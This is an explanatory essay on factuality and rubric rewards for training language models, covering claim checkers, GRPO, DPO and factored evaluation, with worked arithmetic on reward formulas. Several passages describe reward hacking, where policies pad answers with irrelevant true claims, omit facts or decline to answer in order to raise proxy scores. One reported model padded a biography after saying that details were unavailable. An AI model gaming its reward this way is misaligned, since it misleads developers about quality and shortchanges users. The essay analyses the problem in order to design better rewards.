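# Training language models on claim-by-claim and rubric-based rewards

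## How checked claims and graded criteria become a training reward

Claim-by-claim and rubric-based rewards are used to train large language models on tasks that have no answer key. After a language model's initial training, developers can improve it by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a separate program gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that maps each prompt to a distribution over possible answers. In arithmetic or programming, the reward is easy to compute because a program can compare the final number with the correct one or run the code against tests. Biographies and medical advice can't be checked so easily.

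One quick substitute is to ask another language model how good the whole answer is. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that this fails for facts, because even the best models judge the factuality of long answers unreliably and are prone to inventing things themselves. Reward models that learn from human preferences between answers tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting, according to Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

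Alternatively, an evaluator can judge the finished answer in parts. It splits the answer into factual claims, compares it with a checklist, or looks for the milestones of a proof, then combines the separate verdicts into one number. The policy is still an end-to-end model that produces its whole answer, along with any private reasoning, in one run without handing subtasks to another system.

### A biography in the claim checker

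Suppose a prompt asks for a biography of Clara Voss, an invented botanist, and the policy's answer begins by calling her a Swiss botanist, born in Bern in 1861. That sentence contains four atomic claims, short statements that each give one piece of information: she was Swiss, she was a botanist, she was born in Bern, and she was born in 1861. A whole sentence would be too coarse a unit because it can mix supported and unsupported facts. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found this mix in 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies, which averaged 4.4 facts per sentence.

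The next sentence of the answer yields the claim "She catalogued alpine mosses". The claim checker replaces "She" with the person's name so that the claim works as a search query. It then retrieves evidence for each claim, and a language model uses the evidence to label the claim as supported or unsupported. Suppose the whole answer contains 10 claims and the evidence supports all except the birthplace and the year of a medal. Factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims extracted, is 8/10 = 0.8. The detail level, the number of supported claims, is 8.

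In the notation of Min and colleagues, with A the list of claims in answer y and C the knowledge source, precision is

f(y) = (1/|A|) × (number of claims in A that C supports).

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers, so refusals are not counted. A claim counts as supported if a chosen source backs it, whether or not the claim is true. Every claim has equal weight, so Voss's birth year counts as much as the discovery that made her name. Min and colleagues warn that because the score measures only precision, a model can raise it by refusing often or stating fewer facts.

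In the original FActScore procedure, human annotators split biographies of 183 people into facts and checked them against Wikipedia. Each biography had 26 to 41 facts and cost about $4 to annotate. The automated version uses one model to split the biography into facts, retrieves Wikipedia passages, and asks a second model, given those passages, whether each fact is true or false. For each system tested, the average score from its best variants came within 2 percentage points of the human average. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately than a smaller LLaMA-based evaluator, but its averages were often worse because it mostly erred towards "supported". A training reward scores single answers, and errors that cancel out over hundreds of biographies may not cancel out within one.

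FActScore can leave pronouns in claims because it checks each claim against the Wikipedia article of a person already known. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) searches Google instead, so it also rewrites each claim to stand alone and discards claims irrelevant to the question. *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE's original set-up as GPT-3.5-turbo working with Google's results. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) ran SAFE's procedure on five texts and found that the relevance step removed 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

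VeriScore extracts and rewrites claims in one step. It moves through the answer one sentence at a time, showing the extracting model the marked sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that the model can take names and dates from the context. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute, whereas FActScore and SAFE extract every claim. It then uses each claim as a Google query, and a model labels the claim based on up to ten results. Human raters were told to favour claim lists with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was built to produce, and they preferred SAFE's lists in only 26 of 360 comparisons.

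VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results contradict it or leave it undecided, so the label doesn't mean the claim is false. Annotators for Song and colleagues labelled 320 claims by hand and found that the search results contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided.

SAFE and VeriScore also report F1@K, a score that takes account of detail. An answer counts as complete if it has at least K supported claims. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Song and colleagues set K for biographies at 26, the median number of claims in the answers they collected. The Voss biography then has precision 0.8, recall 8/26 ≈ 0.31 and F1@26 ≈ 0.44. Precision and F1@K can rank models quite differently. *HalluLens* cites results for LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. Claude 3 Haiku had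 the highest precision, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Turning such a score into a claim-level reward takes little new mathematics. Chen and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims (8/11 ≈ 0.73 for Voss), which avoids division by zero. They then add a term for level of detail and another for a judge's comparison with a reference answer. Speed was a harder problem, because the original VeriScore needed about two minutes per answer, far too long for training that scores new answers at every step. They cut this to under five seconds by sending the extraction, search and labelling requests in parallel.

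### A rubric in numbers

Claims suit answers whose value lies in their facts. Much advice fails in other ways, for instance by leaving out the warning that mattered, and there the evaluator can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one prompt. A grader, typically another language model, marks each criterion as met or not. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items per prompt, working from reference answers, and gave the items weights of 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall". Here is a made-up rubric of five items with those weights, for a question about a kitchen burn:

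| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 1.0 | yes |
| Names signs that call for a doctor | 1.0 | no |
| Says to cover the burn with a clean dressing | 0.7 | yes |
| Mentions the usual healing time | 0.3 | no |
| Avoids recommending butter or ice | 0.9 | yes |

The reward is the normalized weighted sum, where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise:

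r = Σ(w × c) / Σw = (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3.9 ≈ 0.67.

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics are scored on the same scale. The pitfall item is worded positively, so an answer earns its 0.9 by leaving out the bad advice. The other four are presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something. Adding the healing time would raise this answer's reward to 0.74, and adding the danger signs instead would raise it to 0.92. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the grader decide how to weigh the criteria. Their weighted formula reduces to the ordinary right-or-wrong reward used in mathematics and coding when there is a single criterion of weight 1, checked by a program.

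For proofs, the rubric is a marking scheme for one problem, with a scale from 0 to 7. It lists checkpoints that earn points, items that earn none, and deductions for errors. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trains a small model to prove theorems, reproduces a grader prompt that uses such a scheme. The scale follows the practice of mathematics competitions, and *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) defends it by arguing that grading proofs only as "correct" or "incorrect" misses real differences in quality.

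### From one number to every token

A reward of 0.8 means little alone. If the policy usually scores 0.9 on a prompt, 0.8 is a bad answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict what score to expect; GRPO uses the group's average and saves that expense. The difference between an answer's reward and the average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, is the answer's advantage. With factual precision as the reward, four biographies of Voss might come out like this:

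| Answer | Supported / extracted | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 10 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.63 |
| B | 12 / 20 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.63 |
| C | 6 / 12 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.26 |
| D | 9 / 10 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +1.26 |

The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.158. The update makes A and D more likely and B and C less likely. Clipping limits how much a single update can change the policy, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. Groups are larger in practice. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64.

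Now look at what has happened to the verdicts. The claim checker produced 52 of them for these four answers, and the update receives four numbers. In GRPO's standard form, the advantage of the token at position t in answer i is

Â(i, t) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

and the right-hand side contains no t. Every token of an answer gets the same value. Answer A is the biography with the wrong birthplace, and the token "Bern" receives +0.63, exactly as "botanist" does. The six supported claims in C all receive −1.26. B has more supported claims than any other answer and still loses ground, because precision was the reward and detail was not.

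Training on such a blunt signal can work all the same. Over many groups, answers with invented birthplaces score a little lower on average than answers without them, and the habit becomes rarer. But the checker's knowledge of where the error sits plays no part in this. (Some experiments do pass credit to individual steps, spans or tokens, and *DeepSeekMath* already describes a variant with a separate reward for each reasoning step.)

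Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which the answers' scores hardly differ, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Suppose three answers score 0.80 and a fourth scores 0.81. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, more than D got for beating the average by 0.2, although a gap of 0.01 may be only grading noise. Chen and colleagues use a later variant that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, which gives the fourth answer an advantage of +0.0075. When all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from comparing them in either version.

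### Preparing the scores in advance

GRPO is online reinforcement learning: the policy keeps writing new answers and the evaluator keeps scoring them. Offline preference training puts the scoring first. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the training data is a fixed set of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. For each pair the policy minimizes

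−log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] ),

where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π_ref is the probability under the reference model, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one. The policy writes nothing during this training, and no separate reward model is needed.

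A claim checker can supply the pairs. For their DPO comparison, Chen and colleagues sampled 10 answers per prompt, ran VeriScore on each, and kept the pair with the widest gap in precision, provided that the gap exceeded 0.1 and their lengths differed by at most about 10%. They added the length condition because the more factual answer tends to be shorter, so the model would otherwise learn to write much shorter answers. From the four Voss biographies, this procedure would keep D as the preferred answer and C as the rejected one, if their lengths were close enough, and discard A and B. The size of the gap is also lost, because the DPO loss depends only on which answer won.

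The offline method can use a slow checker because the checker has to run only once. The method also limits the checker's mistakes to a fixed set of answers. In online training, if the policy produces a style of answer that the checker overrates, it will produce more of that style at the next step, and the checker will overrate those answers too.

### Reward hacking

Factual precision, a rubric score and a proof mark are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the quality that developers want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy while the quality stays flat or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each but rewards it only for the attic. The robot therefore earns 1 point for cleaning just the attic and none for cleaning the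 bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values the second result twice as much.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. They prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, only a constant reward avoids this. Nobody should therefore expect to write an unhackable rubric, and the practical question is whether a given amount of training is enough to make the proxy and quality diverge. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter test, which counts hacking only if the trained policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, a model whose score rises sharply while the quality of its answers stays the same has not hacked the reward, although its developers have still been misled.

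The reward curve alone does not show whether the true reward is rising too. In cases that Skalse and colleagues review, the proxy and true rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Chen and colleagues saw a small instance of this in early experiments with claim-level rewards. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model wrote that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

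## The argument for an evaluator that decomposes and a model that does not

The policy writes an answer in one piece, and a claim checker then splits it into claims. The argument for dividing the work this way dates from 2018 and was first made for tasks much harder than writing biographies.

No single person can design a city's transit system or reliably judge someone else's design, and waiting ten years to see how well the buses run gives a very slow training signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called iterated amplification, which builds the signal out of smaller judgments. To answer a question, a person H can ask subquestions of copies of X, the model in training, one after another, and then use the replies to write an answer. X is trained to give that answer directly, without asking subquestions. At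 first X's replies are noise, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. Once X has learned those answers, H can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns too.

Only the teacher breaks the problem into subquestions. The trained model answers in one go, possibly by a method unrelated to those subquestions. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

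The experiments used five toy tasks. In one, X had to say where an element ends up after a permutation of 64 elements is applied to it many times. This task can be split because applying the permutation 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. But a hand-coded algorithm replaced H, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

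In these runs X copied answers, a variant that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications H and the copies of X would instead supply a reward for X to maximize. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) developed a version of that idea called recursive reward modeling. Its example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so the user gives feedback with the help of an assistant agent that summarizes the plot, checks the grammar and assesses the flow of the prose. The user has already trained the assistant in the same way on these simpler jobs.

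The non-profit Ought (2018) studied factored cognition, which splits the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that people can supervise without knowing the big picture. In its early experiments, participants split up the task itself, such as listing the nouns in a sentence. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, which splits the judgment of finished work into small questions that can be answered separately. Participants now had to decide which of two proposed answers was better.

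Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains its switch from decomposing the writing of answers to decomposing their evaluation. If experts or end-to-end models can already write good answers, there is little point in rebuilding that ability from smaller steps. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Splitting up interesting tasks had also produced extremely large trees of subtasks. Finally, a learner that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs to know which failures are worse, and an evaluation supplies that as a reward.

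Ought's president, Andreas Stuhlmüller, worked through an example in a 2019 talk. A judge must decide whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, could have worked. The judge hasn't read the article about it, but two experts have, and one of them is trying to deceive the judge. An expert, asked for the best argument, mentions that a television show built a boat from the material. The judge asks whether the show's makers thought it would work at full scale, and ends up with an easy choice between two sets of quotations, one of which shows that they doubted it. One strategy from these experiments, "Claim Validation", was to split each expert's answer into distinct claims and demand evidence for each, which is close to what a claim checker does now.

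### Where the cost falls

Factored evaluation is slow. One of Ought's trees grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after two months its root question was still unanswered. Models work faster than people, but a system that decomposes questions still has to make many model calls for each one.

If only the evaluator decomposes, the extra model calls that decomposition requires end with training. In Christiano and colleagues' toy experiments, producing one training answer took 3 to 10 calls each to X, the model being trained, and to a second model that imitated the expert, H. They reused each answer about ten times, so the total computation per question roughly doubled. After training, answering a question took one call to X.

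The same sum works for a language model. Let one pass of the policy cost c, and let a decomposed procedure, for answering or for evaluating, cost k times as much. A system that decomposes for every user pays kc per answer for as long as it runs. With an end-to-end policy and a decomposing evaluator, the developer pays (1 + k)c for each of N training answers and then c for each of M answers to users. Leaving aside the cost of the updates themselves, the average per user's answer is

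c × (1 + N(1 + k)/M).

If k = 50 and there are a million training answers and a billion answers to users (all invented figures), the average is about 1.05c per answer to a user, compared with 50c for the system that always decomposes. Users also wait for only one pass, and a slow checker delays only the training run.

This matters because developers can skip a safety method that makes their product worse. Leike and colleagues therefore ask that aligned training be "economical", meaning that it costs no more and performs no worse than other training. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates worse performance, more expensive development and later release. A decomposing evaluator makes development more expensive and delays release, but if the argument holds, it does not make the finished model perform worse.

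The saving depends on the task, though. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize novels by splitting each book into chunks, summarizing the chunks, and then summarizing the joined summaries until one was left. People judged each summary only against the text it was made from, because judgments from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. The finished system still repeats all these steps for every book it summarizes. Wu and colleagues considered training a single model to go straight from book to summary, but expected little saving because most of the computation goes into processing the chunks. The saving is larger for fact-checking, because a model can write a biography without running a separate search for every claim.

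Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues instead that the working system itself should consist of steps that people understand, each supervised on its own merits. It concedes that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one metric, but raises the concern that a sufficiently capable system will pursue a good evaluation by whatever means are easiest. This concern applies to claim-level rewards because the checker examines the finished biography, not how the policy produced it.

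### What the evaluation has to get right

Ought (2020) ran the most direct early test of whether people can judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then backed the claim either with quotations (a depth-1 tree) or with subclaims that were each backed by quotations (a depth-2 tree). A second expert added opposing quotations. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and a claim passed only if every step passed. The test used about 50 claims, half of them true.

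| Depth | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim alone) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 (quotations) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 (subclaims and quotations) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures are favourable to the method because Ought chose the cut-offs for each depth after seeing the data. With another setting, accuracy fell to 0.55, while rejecting every claim would have scored about 0.51. Judges at depth 0 saw no evidence, so the improvement at depth 1 may come from the quotations rather than the splitting. Comparing depth 1 with depth 2 is a better test of splitting, but Ought couldn't tell whether they differed. In a comment on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai called the results not very conclusive and could find no later ones.

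An evaluator that checks a text in parts can catch an error only if it is visible in some part. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations from the review called them "kids" and "brats". The review made clear that they were older, but only through details scattered across the text, so no short quotation could show this. Wu and colleagues met the same problem in *Pride and Prejudice*. A character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, seeing only that passage, reported a marriage proposal.

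The parts also have to be easier to judge than the whole. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it, and their approach requires each assistant's job to be simpler than the job it helps to evaluate. They note that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it, and suggest asking for an explanation as well. In the film-review test, nine false claims passed at one setting of the cut-offs, and Ought attributed eight of them partly to steps that were still too complicated.

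Checking each part separately can also miss problems that no single part covers. Leike and colleagues want the split to be exhaustive, because a new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest training a second agent to point out what a proposed split omits. In Ought's test, one false claim said that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. None established that the politics was the reason for the excitement, and the judges missed this gap even though they had been asked whether the subclaims supported the conclusion. A standard claim checker has no such step, so true claims that combine into a false text can pass.

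Mistakes can also build up from level to level, though Leike and colleagues leave open whether they would. Wu and colleagues found that summaries of whole books got clearly lower ratings than the individual summarizing tasks. Over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Claim checkers have fewer levels, but a badly extracted claim still leads to a bad search and a worthless label.

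### How much of the theory a claim checker uses

A claim checker divides the question of how well the sources support an answer into one question per claim. That is one level of decomposition, or two if the search results for each claim count as another. A rubric has one level of criteria. In Ought's game, each follow-up question went to a new judge, who could ask more follow-ups, until someone could decide without asking. VeriScore has no follow-up questions for claims that the search results leave undecided. It uses the same instructions to split every answer, and no opponent argues that the split has missed something. Language models with a search tool do the judging that people did for Ought and for Wu and colleagues.

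Training with a fixed claim checker lacks the loop in iterated amplification. The checker doesn't improve as the policy learns, so it has to supervise the last and most capable version of the policy with the abilities it had at the start of training. Shallow decomposition alone doesn't rule out iterated amplification. Christiano and colleagues also split each question only once per round, and their method gained depth because the copies of X that answered the subquestions had already learned from earlier rounds. A fixed split doesn't rule it out either, since Wu and colleagues used one and still described their method as a form of iterated amplification.

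A claim checker can still fairly be called a small working example of factored evaluation. It breaks "Is this biography accurate?" into narrower questions, and search results take the place of the quotations in Ought's game.

A sceptic could describe this as ordinary reinforcement learning with a language model as the grader and a better prompt. That description fits rubrics quite well, especially when the grader reads the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating. It fits claim checkers less well, because they look up evidence that a grader working from memory doesn't have. The sceptic could also object that if the checking models are stronger than the policy, any improvement may just come from a strong model teaching a weak one, which we would expect without a theory of amplification.

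### Testing a judge weaker than the policy

To test the theory, experimenters need a judge that fails without help. Ought created one by letting the judge read at most 650 characters of a music review while the experts read all of it. Stuhlmüller suggested widening the gap, for instance by using experts who had read an entire book or who knew physics. A small model could judge a much larger policy's answers to questions whose correct answers the experimenters withhold. It would judge whole answers first, and should do badly. Then it would judge the same answers in parts, with the same search tool and the same amount of computation, so that neither could explain an improvement. Its accuracy should rise as the answers are split further, with the cut-offs fixed in advance.

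A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers could still fail in training, because the policy drifts towards answers that the judge overrates. To test for this, the experimenters would train two copies of the large policy, one on the small judge's scores for whole answers and the other on its scores for separate parts, and check both against the hidden answers throughout training. If the theory is right, the copy trained on part scores will end up more accurate than it started and more accurate than the other copy, even on questions that the judge could not have answered itself. Its accuracy should also keep rising for as long as its reward does. Comparison with a third copy, trained with a strong judge, would show how much of the possible improvement the small judge had produced.

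## What each reward formula encourages, worked out in numbers

Even with a perfect claim checker, a developer would have to decide how to combine its labels into one number. That decision determines which facts the model is rewarded for stating, and the developer can predict much of its effect with simple arithmetic before any training.

In the Clara Voss biography example, suppose the policy assigns each possible claim a probability p of being true. The calculations below rest on three assumptions. The checker labels a claim as supported exactly when it is true. The probabilities are known and accurate, so half of the claims at 0.5 are true. The claims are independent, so one error doesn't make another more likely. Real policies and checkers meet none of these conditions exactly. Results without a named source are illustrations calculated from the formulas, not experimental findings.

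The policy has ten facts about Voss at 0.95 and ten guesses at 0.5, perhaps dates and prizes. It also has an endless supply of filler claims at 0.99, which are true but don't help answer the question, such as that mosses are plants. T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number supported and U is the number unsupported. The table gives the expected reward for five possible answers. The last column is F1 with K = 26, calculated from the expected number of supported claims.

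| Answer | F/T | F/(T+1) | F − 2U | All-or-nothing | F1@26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten facts, ten guesses | 0.725 | 0.690 | 3.5 | 0.0006 | 0.630 |
| Ten facts | 0.950 | 0.864 | 8.5 | 0.599 | 0.528 |
| Ten facts, ten guesses, twenty fillers | 0.858 | 0.837 | 22.9 | 0.0005 | 0.923 |
| Ten facts, twenty fillers | 0.977 | 0.945 | 27.9 | 0.490 | 0.988 |
| One filler | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.97 | 0.990 | 0.073 |

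Most readers would probably want the ten facts alone, or the ten facts with the guesses marked as doubtful. But the ten facts alone don't score highest under any of the five formulas. A single empty sentence scores highest under precision and the all-or-nothing reward, and the padded answer without guesses scores highest under the other three.

### Precision and its smoothed form

Expected precision is the average of the p values, so a new claim raises it only if its p exceeds the current average. The ten guesses lower the average from 0.95 to 0.725, and deleting them restores it. Deleting the least certain remaining claim raises the average further whenever the remaining claims differ in certainty, because that claim is below average. Adding twenty fillers to the full biography also raises its expected precision, from 0.725 to 0.858, without correcting any of the guesses.

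Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use F/(T+1) instead. A new claim raises this reward if (F + p)/(T + 2) > F/(T + 1), which simplifies to

p > F/(T + 1).

The threshold is now the current reward, which is always below precision, especially in short answers. At a precision of 0.99, one claim scores only 0.495, ten score 0.90 and a hundred score 0.98, so a model can no longer get a high reward by stopping after one safe sentence. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this reward rises with the number of claims when precision stays fixed.

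The extra 1 therefore replaces an incentive to omit with an incentive to pad. Padding also makes it harder for a real fact to increase the reward. An answer with 24 fillers has a reward of 0.9504, and adding a fact about Voss at 0.95 would lower it slightly. With enough filler available, the highest-scoring biography contains nothing about its subject.

The reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues can also include a term for detail, λ log(1 + F). For the biography with ten facts and ten guesses, this lowers the inclusion threshold from 0.69 to about 0.68 if λ is 0.01, and to about 0.61 if λ is 0.1. The policy should then state more of the facts it is less sure of. However, the term rewards filler as much as useful detail, because F counts any supported claim.

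### When a relevance bonus is too small

To discourage filler, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add a bonus of 0.1 when a judge prefers the answer over one from a reference model. Suppose an answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 earns the bonus. Its reward is 9/11 + 0.1 ≈ 0.918. Now suppose that adding twenty true but irrelevant claims makes it lose the bonus. With 29 supported claims out of 30, its reward is 29/31 ≈ 0.935. The reward still rises, because the fraction increases by 0.117 and the lost bonus is only 0.1.

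Fourteen fillers are enough to break even in this case. A weaker answer, with 12 supported claims out of 20, needs only seven to make up for the lost bonus. Filler can push F/(T+1) towards 1 but never past it, so a bonus is sure to outweigh padding only if it is at least 1 − F/(T+1). That is 0.18 for the stronger answer and 0.43 for the weaker one. The bonus therefore has to be largest for prompts on topics the policy has learned least about, where it can also offer the least information.

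These calculations assume that padding turns a certain win into a certain loss, but a relevant answer may often lose anyway, and a padded one may sometimes win. If padding cut the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected drop in reward would be only 0.03, and three fillers would offset it for the answer with 9 of 10.

A bonus of 0.1 can still affect training. If the four biographies in a GRPO group differ by only 0.02 in F/(T+1), the judge's verdict determines which of them the update reinforces. The policy may also never generate an answer with fourteen fillers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues got more preferred answers with the bonus than without it, so the protection does not always fail, though the calculation shows where it can.

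### Recall and F1 with a fixed K

Used alone as a reward, recall at K, or min(F/K, 1), would make every claim with any chance of being true worth adding until the answer had K supported claims. Below that point, the formula for F1@K simplifies:

F1@K = 2F/(T + K).

Adding a claim raises the expected score if p > F/(T + K), which is half the current F1. The original Voss biography scored 0.44, so its threshold is 0.22, and the policy should add a birth year even if it assigns that year only a 25% chance of being right. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold below K is at most 0.5, so any claim that is more likely true than false raises the expected score.

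The incentive changes abruptly once F reaches K. Recall stays at 1 and F1 becomes 2P/(1 + P), where P is precision, so a new claim helps only if its p exceeds P. A guess with p = 0.5 can therefore be worth adding to an answer with 20 supported claims but worth deleting from one with 30.

The score depends heavily on K. Song and colleagues derive K from the tested models' own answers, so the score also depends on which models are in the pool, as Amatya and colleagues found. The same biographies from an untrained Llama model scored 0.442 with K = 5 and 0.331 with K = 29. This is a nuisance when comparing models, but in a training reward, a different K changes which claims are worth making.

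FactAlign, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, labels an answer desirable for training if its F1@100 exceeds a threshold and undesirable otherwise. On the test prompts in the reproduction, its starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged about 46 claims per answer, of which 30.5 were supported. These averages give an F1 of about 0.42, so an added claim would need only about a 21% chance of being true to raise the expected score. The incentive to guess ends at 100 supported claims, and few answers would come close to that number.

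Using one K for all biographies also doesn't account for how much is known about each person. Suppose the sources record only 12 facts about Voss. A biography that states only those 12 has an F1@26 of 24/38 ≈ 0.63, and adding 14 filler claims would raise it to 1. For a famous physicist with hundreds of recorded facts, more detail earns no further reward after the 26th fact. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues object that K doesn't reflect how many claims a full answer should contain. They report the number of supported claims instead, which avoids the arbitrary constant but doesn't limit padding either.

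Measuring true recall requires a list of what the answer should contain. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, study tasks where the prompt supplies that list. In one setting, the model must include every claim and add no others. With 20 supplied claims, leaving one out gives an F1 of about 0.97, and including all 20 plus five others gives 0.89. Omission and padding both lower the score, even when the padding is true. An open question such as "Who was Clara Voss?" comes with no such list. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly addresses this with a checklist of verified facts already in the starting model's knowledge. It rewards recall of those facts, so filler that isn't on the checklist doesn't increase recall.

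### A fixed charge for each error

Another option is to add up the claims instead of averaging them. Each supported claim earns 1 point and each unsupported one costs c points, so the reward is F − cU. A claim's expected contribution is p − c(1 − p), which is positive when

p > c/(1 + c).

The threshold is 0.5 if c = 1, 0.67 if c = 2 and 0.9 if c = 9. A developer who wants only claims that are at least 80% certain can set c to 4. Under this rule, whether a claim raises the expected reward depends only on its own probability, whereas adding a claim that is probably true can lower expected precision if the rest of the answer is more certain.

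In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply a similar cut-off inside the policy's reasoning. They train models to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable ones. They describe such a threshold as approximately optimal when some mistakes are worse than others. Their method also addresses a practical difficulty with all these rules, which is that a policy must be able to tell which of its claims are doubtful before it can selectively drop them.

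If c is 0, every claim with any chance of support is worth making. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) reports a similar case. Its scoring rewards claims that recur across a model's own answers and penalizes claims that don't. Without the penalty, the scoring favoured longer answers, and a model trained on it made about as many claims as one trained to prefer the longest answer.

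F − cU has no upper limit, which is its weakness. With c = 2, each filler claim with a 0.99 chance of being supported adds 0.97 points on average, and the hundredth adds as much as the first. Under F/(T+1), each additional filler claim adds less than the one before.

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. KnowRL, a method for short questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the policy has probability p of being correct, an attempt earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average. Amatya and colleagues work out that the policy should therefore decline whenever p is below 2/3. A small model facing obscure questions could decline almost all of them.

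### All-or-nothing

An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if the checker finds no error anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise. With independent claims, its expected value is the product of their probabilities:

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

This reward multiplies the claims' probabilities of being correct. Each is at most 1, so no claim can raise the reward and every uncertain one lowers it. Ten facts at 0.95 give 0.599. Adding one guess at 0.5 halves that, and adding ten such guesses reduces it to 0.0006. Filler no longer helps, since adding twenty claims at 0.99 lowers the reward from 0.599 to 0.490. An answer with no claims scores 1, the maximum.

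Independence matters more here than elsewhere, because expected precision is the same whether or not errors are correlated. If the ten facts were either all correct or all wrong, for instance because they all depended on having the right Clara Voss, the expected reward would be 0.95 instead of 0.599, and cutting nine of them would not raise it.

Only one part of the training objective favours detail. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting model. By a standard result that also underlies DPO, the best policy for this objective is

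π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Two error-free answers have the same r, so training keeps their relative odds the same as in the starting model. If the starting model wrote an error-free biography with 15 facts twice as often as one with 3, the trained policy should too. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the policy to cut facts it reliably gets right.

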